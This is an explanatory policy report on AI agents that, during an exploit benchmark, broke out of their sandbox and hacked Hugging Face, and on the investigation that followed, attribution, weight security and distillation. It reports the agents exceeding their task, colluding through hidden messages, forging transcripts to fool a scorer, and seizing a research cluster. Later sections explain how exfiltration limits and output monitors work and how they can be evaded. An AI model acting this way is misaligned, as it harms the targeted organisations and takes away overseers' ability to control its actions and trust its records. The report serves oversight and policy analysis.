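The hackers in the earlier cases worked for governments or criminal gangs. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although no person had told them to. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. By then it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

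### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

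The agents communicated by leaving messages in a shared internal store of software packages. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated their behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package store, found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

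The two inquiries differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected a scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. In its later account, OpenAI accepts that many agents already had their flags, but still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver.

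Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack anyway.

The known damage was modest. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises Hugging Face's own findings. The agents took about 17,600 actions over five days and accessed five customer datasets and internal credentials, but the company found no sign that it had shipped altered software to its users. The agents also used accounts on four other services. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI did not notice this until 19 July. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what the messages meant.

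### Pauses, a lawsuit and the European inquiry

OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed training runs and called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies paused training new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

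Fifteen American states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and accuses it of misleading the public about safety. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

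The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. The AI Act exempts research, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers agents that escape from a test. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

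### METR's inquiry

In late July, METR urged AI companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, The Decoder reported. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says METR then reached an agreement on 29 July with OpenAI, which had asked for the analysis. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

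The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour.

The investigators saw the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. The investigators checked this set by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. The result suggested that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Future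 investigators could use the same check to test whether a company has held back evidence, without needing access to all its systems.

The agreement excluded much from the investigation. The investigators did not examine the agents' first contacts in May, the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, or the company's safeguards and planned fixes. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the research model, and they could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They also could not tell Hugging Face how much the agents had taken, because its losses were outside their remit.

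The investigators also had too much to read, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was assessing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

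OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed no more than thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over a hundred, and it cut some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators secured the right to describe the terms of their work and to say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement. They wrote that it had not. They admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to deter other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stood by their conclusions.

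This was a serious inquiry, and it corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. But the company under investigation chose the investigators, set the dates and controlled the evidence. METR could only ask for access. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a subpoena, which is a legal demand that a company can be taken to court for ignoring. However, METR published its findings within a month, while prosecutors usually keep their evidence private until a case reaches court.

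### Did the United States owe anything to foreign victims?

Little international law applies here. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that American officials ordered or directed the test, so the attack was not an act of the United States under the control tests that apply to proxies. Hugging Face is also an American company, although its founders are French and it has an office in Paris. A foreign government could complain only if the agents had harmed someone on its territory or one of its nationals. The Commission is trying to find out, among other things, whether they did.

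An attack like this could easily have a foreign victim. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* mentions another group of AI agents that ran a German wiki for two months before two outside researchers noticed. If agents like these worked from servers in the United States, Germany might invoke due diligence, but it would struggle to show that the American government knew about them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not notice the attack until a week after it had ended, and the government is unlikely to have known sooner. A duty that begins when the victim gives notice would not have helped either, because Hugging Face did not know whom to notify and had already stopped the intrusion.

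Germany could instead argue that the United States should have regulated such tests in advance. Environmental law offers some support for this argument. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must adopt suitable rules for private operators and monitor their compliance. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm would have states require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, based on a risk assessment. These articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm with physical causes and effects, such as pollution or flooding. They would not cover copied data, but might cover a blackout caused by an escaped agent.

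The argument will be stronger if a similar attack happens again. In July the United States could say that the danger was new. Since then OpenAI has warned that many other companies' models will soon have similar abilities, and California has called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A government that does nothing after such warnings would find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the risk, even if it knew nothing about a particular attack. The United States would still reply that it does not accept due diligence as binding in cyberspace.

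For a foreign victim, the more urgent danger is blaming the wrong party. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company, its engineers would have found a skilled intruder using previously unknown flaws, and might have traced the traffic to American servers. They could reasonably have suspected American intelligence. The best evidence against that suspicion would have been in OpenAI's records, and Beijing would have had little reason to trust an American company to choose which records to share. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and take questions. It also quotes a post in which China's state broadcaster asked whether the United States should not first investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits. In such a case, an independent investigation could help both governments by showing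 that neither had attacked the other.

### How investigators trace an attack

OpenAI traced the July attack from its own records. A state that carries out an attack has strong reasons to keep such records secret, so investigators usually start from the victim's machines. They recover the attacker's code and commands, identify the servers that sent them, and look for the same code, servers or habits in earlier attacks. Matches let them attribute the attack to a group, which they may know only by a nickname such as Sandworm. Identifying the people or government office behind the group is a separate step that often depends on a hacker's mistake, an informant or a spy agency's access to the attacker's network.

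The security company Mandiant took all these steps in *APT1*, its 2013 report on a Chinese group that had stolen data from at least 141 organisations. It watched the hackers connect to their attack servers 1,905 times. In 97 per cent of these sessions, they used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. Some of the addresses led to the district where the Chinese army's Unit 61398 had its headquarters, and some of the hackers had reused personal nicknames elsewhere online. Mandiant concluded that the group was Unit 61398, which China denied. American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers in 2014.

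None of these clues is conclusive alone. Anyone can rent a server in Shanghai or change a keyboard setting, and hackers have planted false evidence. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the code matched a North Korean group's work so exactly that researchers first suspected North Korea. The security company Kaspersky then found that this part didn't fit the rest of the program, so someone must have copied it in. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's GRU over the attack. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that another Russian group, Turla, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers, so its attacks would have looked Iranian to some victims.

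AI-written code gives investigators fewer similarities to find, as the Polish case suggested. But an agent that runs on a company's servers leaves a detailed record there, as OpenAI's did, often including the reasons for each step. Police have never had such a record of a human hacker's thoughts. Investigators depend on the company to share the record, however, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on private machines doesn't have to keep one.

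### How much proof is enough?

Different decisions require different amounts of proof. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Intelligence agencies state "high" or "moderate" confidence, but these labels don't give the public the reasons behind them. No single standard applies between states, though the International Court of Justice has asked for fully conclusive evidence when one state accuses another of something as grave as genocide.

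One case at the International Court of Justice resembles the problem of cyber attribution. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. Other mines in the area carried serial numbers matching those on mines from an Iranian vessel. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed two Iranian oil platforms. In 2003 the Court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and found that it did not justify the attack. Matching code in two pieces of malware is weaker evidence than matching serial numbers, because code is easier to copy.

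A state can act without going to court, and most do. It needs no proof to expel diplomats. Countermeasures are riskier, because a state that takes them against the wrong country has itself broken the law. In the 2015 norms, UN experts agreed that states should substantiate their accusations. But Britain said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a government to publish its evidence, and the United States takes the same view.

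Governments often have a good reason to keep evidence secret. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it published so little evidence that many independent experts doubted the finding. The *New York Times* reported the following month that American intelligence had earlier broken into North Korean networks and watched from inside. Publishing evidence from that operation would have shown North Korea where to look for the intruders.

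Accused states use this secrecy to dismiss the findings. Russia and China routinely demand evidence and call whatever they receive insufficient. China also makes its own accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin accused three people of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the US National Security Agency. Neither Beijing nor Western governments give much weight to the other's accusations. Private companies don't solve the problem, since most of the best-known ones are American or depend on Western customers. The United States also distrusts foreign companies, and banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024 because the company is Russian. A rival state can therefore reject almost any finding because of who made it, without discussing the evidence.

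### Who could investigate?

*Stateless Attribution* (2017), by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical experts, lawyers and policy scholars from many countries. Governments would have no seats. The consortium would investigate major attacks with the victim's cooperation and publish its evidence and methods so that other experts could check them. Nobody has set it up in that form. Independence from governments would make its findings more credible, but it would lack their intelligence and have no right to enter the suspect's territory. Funding that nobody objects to would also be hard to find, as Microsoft's sponsorship of the study shows.

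*Toward a Digital Ceasefire* (Dewan, 2025) records a looser idea from an October 2025 session at the Paris Peace Forum with the digital rights group Access Now. Someone "floated" an independent monitoring body as a partial solution. Companies would give it data on attacks, which it would pass to existing treaty mechanisms. This would use companies' technical knowledge and could spare them from accusing a government themselves, which exposes them to economic or legal retaliation. However, the participants were discussing ceasefires between parties at war, and the summary has no plan for peacetime. It also does not explain who would run the body or whether it could name culprits.

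Chemical-weapons inspection has the strongest legal basis. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors seal samples, record everyone who handles them, and send portions to at least two approved laboratories in different countries. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Later that year, after Russia had blocked the renewal of an earlier joint inquiry with the UN, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the users of chemical weapons in Syria. In 2020 the team set up to do this found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks. Syria had refused to let the team in, and both Syria and Russia rejected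 the result.

Air-accident investigation requires less of governments. Under the rules of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes must open an inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may take part. A preliminary report should follow within 30 days, and the final one within a year if possible. The purpose is to prevent another crash, so the report establishes causes without assigning blame. Manufacturers contribute engineers and data because they know the aircraft best. They cannot edit the findings, which is the main difference from METR's arrangement with OpenAI.

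| Model | Who starts the inquiry | Access to evidence | Does it name those responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | The company concerned | What the company agrees to share | OpenAI had already identified itself |
| RAND's consortium | The consortium, with the victim's cooperation | The victim's systems and public data | Yes |
| Paris Peace Forum idea | Not settled | Data from companies | Not settled |
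| Chemical weapons | Member states or the OPCW | Treaty right to inspect, which Syria denied to one team | In Syria, since 2018 |
| Air accidents | The country where the crash occurred | Wreckage, flight recorders and makers' data | Causes only, without blame |

The air-accident model best suits incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because nobody disputes who owned the agents and the most useful questions are why they escaped and how to prevent further escapes. In 2022 the United States set up a roughly similar domestic body for cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It could not compel companies to hand over evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A new body would need the legal power to compel evidence, and its members would need protection from dismissal.

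The same model is less satisfying for an attack by a state, because the victim usually wants to know who did it, but an agreed account of the facts would still be useful. After the attack on Poland, two companies and the national emergency team disagreed over which Russian agency was responsible. An investigator with access to all their data could have compared the server evidence with the malware evidence and published the reasons for preferring one. Poland could then have drawn its own legal conclusion from a record that Russia would find harder to dismiss as Poland's version of events.

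### Objections

Much of the best evidence comes from spying, and no government will reveal its methods to an international team that might include a rival's agents. In 2018 the Dutch expelled four Russian military intelligence officers caught trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car park. Investigators can still learn a great deal from the victim's machines and companies' records. They could publish what they find and let governments add secret evidence if they wish. They would then often identify a group of hackers but not the state behind it, much as the OPCW identified the chemical used in Salisbury but not who used it. This is a loss, but others could at least check the more limited finding.

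**Refused access.** Russia would not let investigators into a GRU office. Investigators don't always need such access, because most of an attack takes place on the victim's computers and on rented servers in third countries. If a state refuses access, a treaty could let investigators rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as Britain was allowed to in the Corfu Channel case. The treaty should not treat refusal as an admission of guilt, because the state may be protecting unrelated secrets. Sometimes the evidence becomes available later. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Moscow secretly recovered the flight recorders and kept them for almost ten years. Investigators reopened the case when Russia released them.

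An attacker who knows the investigator's methods can plant misleading clues, but making every clue agree is much harder, as the Olympic malware showed. Building on the OPCW's use of separate laboratories, the investigator could also give the same evidence to teams in different countries, without telling them one another's results, and publish any disagreement. Some cases will remain unsolved, and the investigator must be free to say so.

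**Altered logs.** The agents at OpenAI worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7 per cent. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about them was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. These findings are less dramatic than The Next Web's report that the agents had forged logs to hide the attack. However, the investigators could not rule out having missed better forgeries. The copy of the message board also dated from 20 July, by which time the agents had enough control over the system storing it to change messages.

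To prevent agents from altering the record of their actions, AI companies would need to send a copy of every action, as it happens, to a separate system that the agents cannot reach. Investigators can also compare records from the two sides of an attack. Hugging Face independently recovered its record of 17,600 actions from its own servers, so an agent that had altered OpenAI's transcripts would have had to alter Hugging Face's records to match. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not include that comparison, but an investigator acting for both companies could make it.

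**Dependence on AI.** No small team can read a thousand transcripts of that length, and an international body would face the same problem in every large incident involving agents. It could reduce the risk of a biased reading by using models from several developers, none of them involved in the attack, and by having people check a random sample of the results. It would also need permission to use models without the usual cyber filters. Those filters hampered METR's work until OpenAI lifted them, and an investigator should not have to ask the company it is investigating for that kind of access.

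## Protecting model weights from theft, copying and uncontrolled release

Anthropic could cut off the hackers behind the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign only because they used Claude through Anthropic's service. With a copy of Claude's weights, they could have continued on their own machines, and Anthropic might never have learned of the campaign.

Stolen weights also come without most of the maker's safeguards. In summer 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public but kept Claude Mythos 5 for invited organisations because of its hacking ability. The two models have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own document. They differ in the coverage of their classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would not get the classifiers, and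 so would in effect have Mythos 5. The thief could also train away the model's own refusals.

Theft would also prevent the maker from seeing how the model was used. Anthropic (2026) found in its September threat report that autonomous attack methods, which it had first documented in one suspected state-sponsored campaign, had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In one breach, CyberScoop reports, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 access tokens, a kind of digital key, from over 40 corporate customers of Microsoft's cloud in about 34 hours. Anthropic could study such cases because it monitors its own service, but only the thief could monitor a stolen model.

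A developer also cannot take back model weights once others have copied them. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and accessed Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. It cut them off within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and nobody took the weights. Meta could not cut off access to its LLaMA model after the weights leaked in 2023. It had given them to researchers that February, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already made copies that it could not trace.

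### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of this problem uses the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on how someone might steal a model and how well a developer would have to protect it. RAND wanted developers and policymakers to share a technical language. Without one, a company that calls its security strong may mean only that it keeps out ordinary criminals.

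The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw that the developer has not fixed;
- using stolen passwords or keys;
- undermining the system that decides who has access;
- getting round the main security system altogether;
- exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI, such as working out weights from a model's answers;
- reaching data or networks that the developer believes are isolated;
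- entering a building and tampering with the machines;
- corrupting hardware or software before the developer buys it;
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees.

A developer with excellent network security could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. The five security levels therefore describe which attackers a developer can stop, whatever method those attackers use.

| Level | Attack that a developer should be able to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
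|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional but opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

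The biggest change comes between SL3 and SL4, when the attacker is no longer a criminal gang but a state agency. A state agency has more money and can also intercept communications and protect its hackers from arrest. Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

Because the levels are defined by the attackers a developer can withstand, a developer can fall to a lower level when attackers improve, even if its defenses stay the same. An operation that took ten experienced people in 2024 may now take two people and a group of AI agents, at a much lower cost. A treaty that simply required "SL4" would need someone to keep updating what SL4 requires.

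### What developers say they can resist

Anthropic says its security is meant to stop most non-state attackers. It described more than 100 controls when it introduced its current standard in May 2025, and its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable ones. For example, a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and staff computers run only pre-approved software. Even an attacker with valid passwords cannot perform sensitive operations from an unapproved network.

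The same report excludes two kinds of thief from the standard: state hackers who use new chains of unknown flaws, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not skill, so it may cover a good part of the engineering staff. Anthropic's (2026) policy history shows that the company widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. The exclusion leaves a large gap, because a foreign intelligence service would naturally try to recruit an employee if hacking failed.

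Anthropic's August report also said that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could reliably stop such attackers. ai.rud.is summarises three reasons the report gave for expecting the problem to get worse. Developers keep adding data centres run by different companies, some with weaker security than others. AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. And as developers close off other ways of misusing or copying their models, theft becomes relatively more attractive.

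Outside assessments are no more favourable. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews that place both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, co-author of the *Foreign Affairs* article on agents and restraint, told the *Financial Times* that neither company had fully reached SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, since an outsider cannot see most controls, but it does little to weaken the main point, which Anthropic had already conceded in August.

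OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, and companies that host models, to secure their systems. OpenAI's best public evidence for this is its own accident, the Hugging Face break-in, which the paper cites. OpenAI's agents began that attack inside OpenAI's own network, as a disloyal employee would, so the incident raises more concern about insider risk than about the company's outer defences.

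Both companies are trying to improve their security by hiring people who know how foreign spies work, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has also recommended SL4 for the whole industry, although it does not meet that standard itself, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This may be because strong security slows research, and each company would be more willing to accept the delay if its competitors had to accept it too. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should make them.

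### How a limit on outgoing data works

A developer that cannot keep every intruder out can still make the weights slow to remove, because they are very large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 100 megabits a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
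- At 1 megabit a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A physical limit on how much data can leave a data centre works even when every other defence has failed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, however clever the attack. The same is true if an AI model tries to copy itself out.

A slow theft also gives defenders more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calculates the chance that a thief finishes undetected as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 1 per cent, a thief who needs one day succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one who needs 93 days succeeds 39 per cent of the time. If p is 5 per cent, the thief who needs 93 days succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Compressed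 weights take less time to copy, so whoever sets the limit has to allow for compression.

This protection also limits how many customers the model can serve, because its answers leave through the same connection. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough for some 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second, but a popular service needs thousands of times more capacity. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests two ways to narrow the gap. Text compresses much better than weights do, so the developer can compress answers before they leave. The developer could also keep the strongest model behind the limited connection and have a weaker model outside send it very short questions, then write the full reply.

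*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for the highest security level, proposes building the limit on outgoing data into hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. The standard acknowledges that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Anthropic says its own limit makes a large theft slower and easier to detect, but does not claim that it makes one impossible.

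A hard limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The limit also has to cover the combined output of every site that holds a copy, since ten data centres limited to 1 megabit a second each can together release 10 megabits a second. The developer needs an exception for moving the model to new data centres, which an intruder may try to abuse. An attacker can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, though this is slower. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks a random sample of outputs for such hidden data. The check fails if the attacker can predict which outputs the server will examine.

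Small files can be stolen quickly even over a slow connection. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of Chinese companies. A five-megabyte file of that kind would cross a one-megabit-per-second connection in 40 seconds. An intruder who can give orders to a model inside the data centre can use it without removing any files.

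### The distillation dispute

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

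In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a threat report published the same week, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu. In February Anthropic had said that three laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

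Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that, after the September accusations, Beijing warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. Beijing probably meant retaliation in general, since "countermeasures" in the legal sense are only responses to unlawful acts. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

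China is right that distillation is a standard technique, and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so unauthorised distillation is a breach of contract, and perhaps fraud if the customer lied about its identity. Chinese companies could reply that American developers trained on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

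The security concern is easier to defend than the commercial one. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the copier's model in a high-risk field, such as hacking or biology. If each transcript takes up 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total one gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter model, and would cross the 1-megabit connection in a little over two hours. A transfer limit that delays theft of the weights by 93 days would therefore hardly delay distillation, in which the data leaves as answers that a customer has paid for.

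A rule against stealing weights would not cover any of this. The copier takes no file and may never break into a computer. Its new model has different weights from the original, so an inspector who compared the two sets would find no match. The copier may not have an account either, because, as Martindale notes, it can buy conversations that other people have had with the original model.

Developers can make their models' outputs less useful for training. Anthropic gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase much of what Claude writes between tool calls. When it trained test models on the altered transcripts, they improved less at coding and hacking, though the results for biology were mixed. According to ai.rud.is, only Fable 5 had both defences at the time, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate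 attempts to bypass them.

An international ban on distillation would be hard to draft without also prohibiting ordinary research. States might agree more easily to act against fraudulent access to models, for example by prosecuting companies that open thousands of accounts under false names. The NSA's warning would then concern conduct that most countries already punish.

### Published weights

Many developers publish their models' weights. Most of the leading Chinese models that are publicly known are open-weight, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, after removing hacking material from the model's training data. American companies also publish the weights of some models, usually weaker than the ones they sell.

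Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, which limits how long protection against theft can keep a capability from a thief. Suppose open models catch up with a closed model after six months. A thief who takes 93 days to copy the closed model then has about three months of advantage left, and a developer that prevents the theft delays the thief's access to that capability by six months at most. Six months could matter a great deal in a crisis, and it would also let software makers fix many flaws before anyone else could find them.

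The delay may be shorter for hacking than for other skills. Research by the security company AISLE, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggested that small, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos Preview could. However, AISLE worked with flaws that Anthropic had already announced, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it first. ai.rud.is describes GLM 5.3, a published Chinese model, as equal to Mythos 5 in capability, but presents this as an opinion. The other parts of an attack system are already free. PentAGI, a public program named by Anthropic, reproduces much of the system used in the 2025 espionage campaign, so an attacker only has to supply a model good enough to run it.

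There are still serious arguments for publishing model weights. A hospital or ministry can run a published model on its own computers to search its software for flaws, without sending patient records or network plans to a foreign company, and it keeps the model if relations with the United States break down. Defenders also need models that answer questions about attacks. METR persuaded a supplier to lift its filters, but few defenders could do the same. The Toronto team could study an AI worm because it could download a model and run it in isolation. If the strongest models stay closed, a handful of companies will decide which defenders can use them.

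Open release gives attackers the same benefits as defenders, and the developer can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It helps defenders most when they can act on what the model finds. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a water utility may take a year to install the fix. I think this favours giving defenders a model some time before publishing it, rather than permanently banning publication. OpenAI argues for something similar when it calls the present a "defender's window", although it sells closed models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The argument is far from settled. In August 2026, *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered two new open letters, one on the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for limits on the pace of AI development.

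### What states could promise one another

Copying weights without permission is a crime in most countries, but international law does not clearly forbid states from doing it in peacetime. States disagree about whether remote hacking can violate sovereignty, so a victim state would have a stronger case if a foreign state's agent entered the data centre than if its hacker copied the weights from abroad. World Trade Organization rules require members to protect trade secrets in their own legal systems, but do not clearly forbid them from spying abroad.

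States could fill this gap with a duty to secure weights, a promise not to steal them, or a duty to report theft. The table shows how each would apply to the main ways a model's abilities can spread.

| How the ability spreads | Duty to secure | Promise not to steal | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers copy the weights | Makes it harder | Forbids it | Applies once the developer notices |
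| A state recruits an employee | Makes it harder if the standard covers insiders | Forbids it | Applies once the developer notices |
| Criminals copy the weights | Makes it harder | Applies only if a state directs them | Applies once the developer notices |
| A competitor distils the model | Has little effect | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The developer publishes the weights | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

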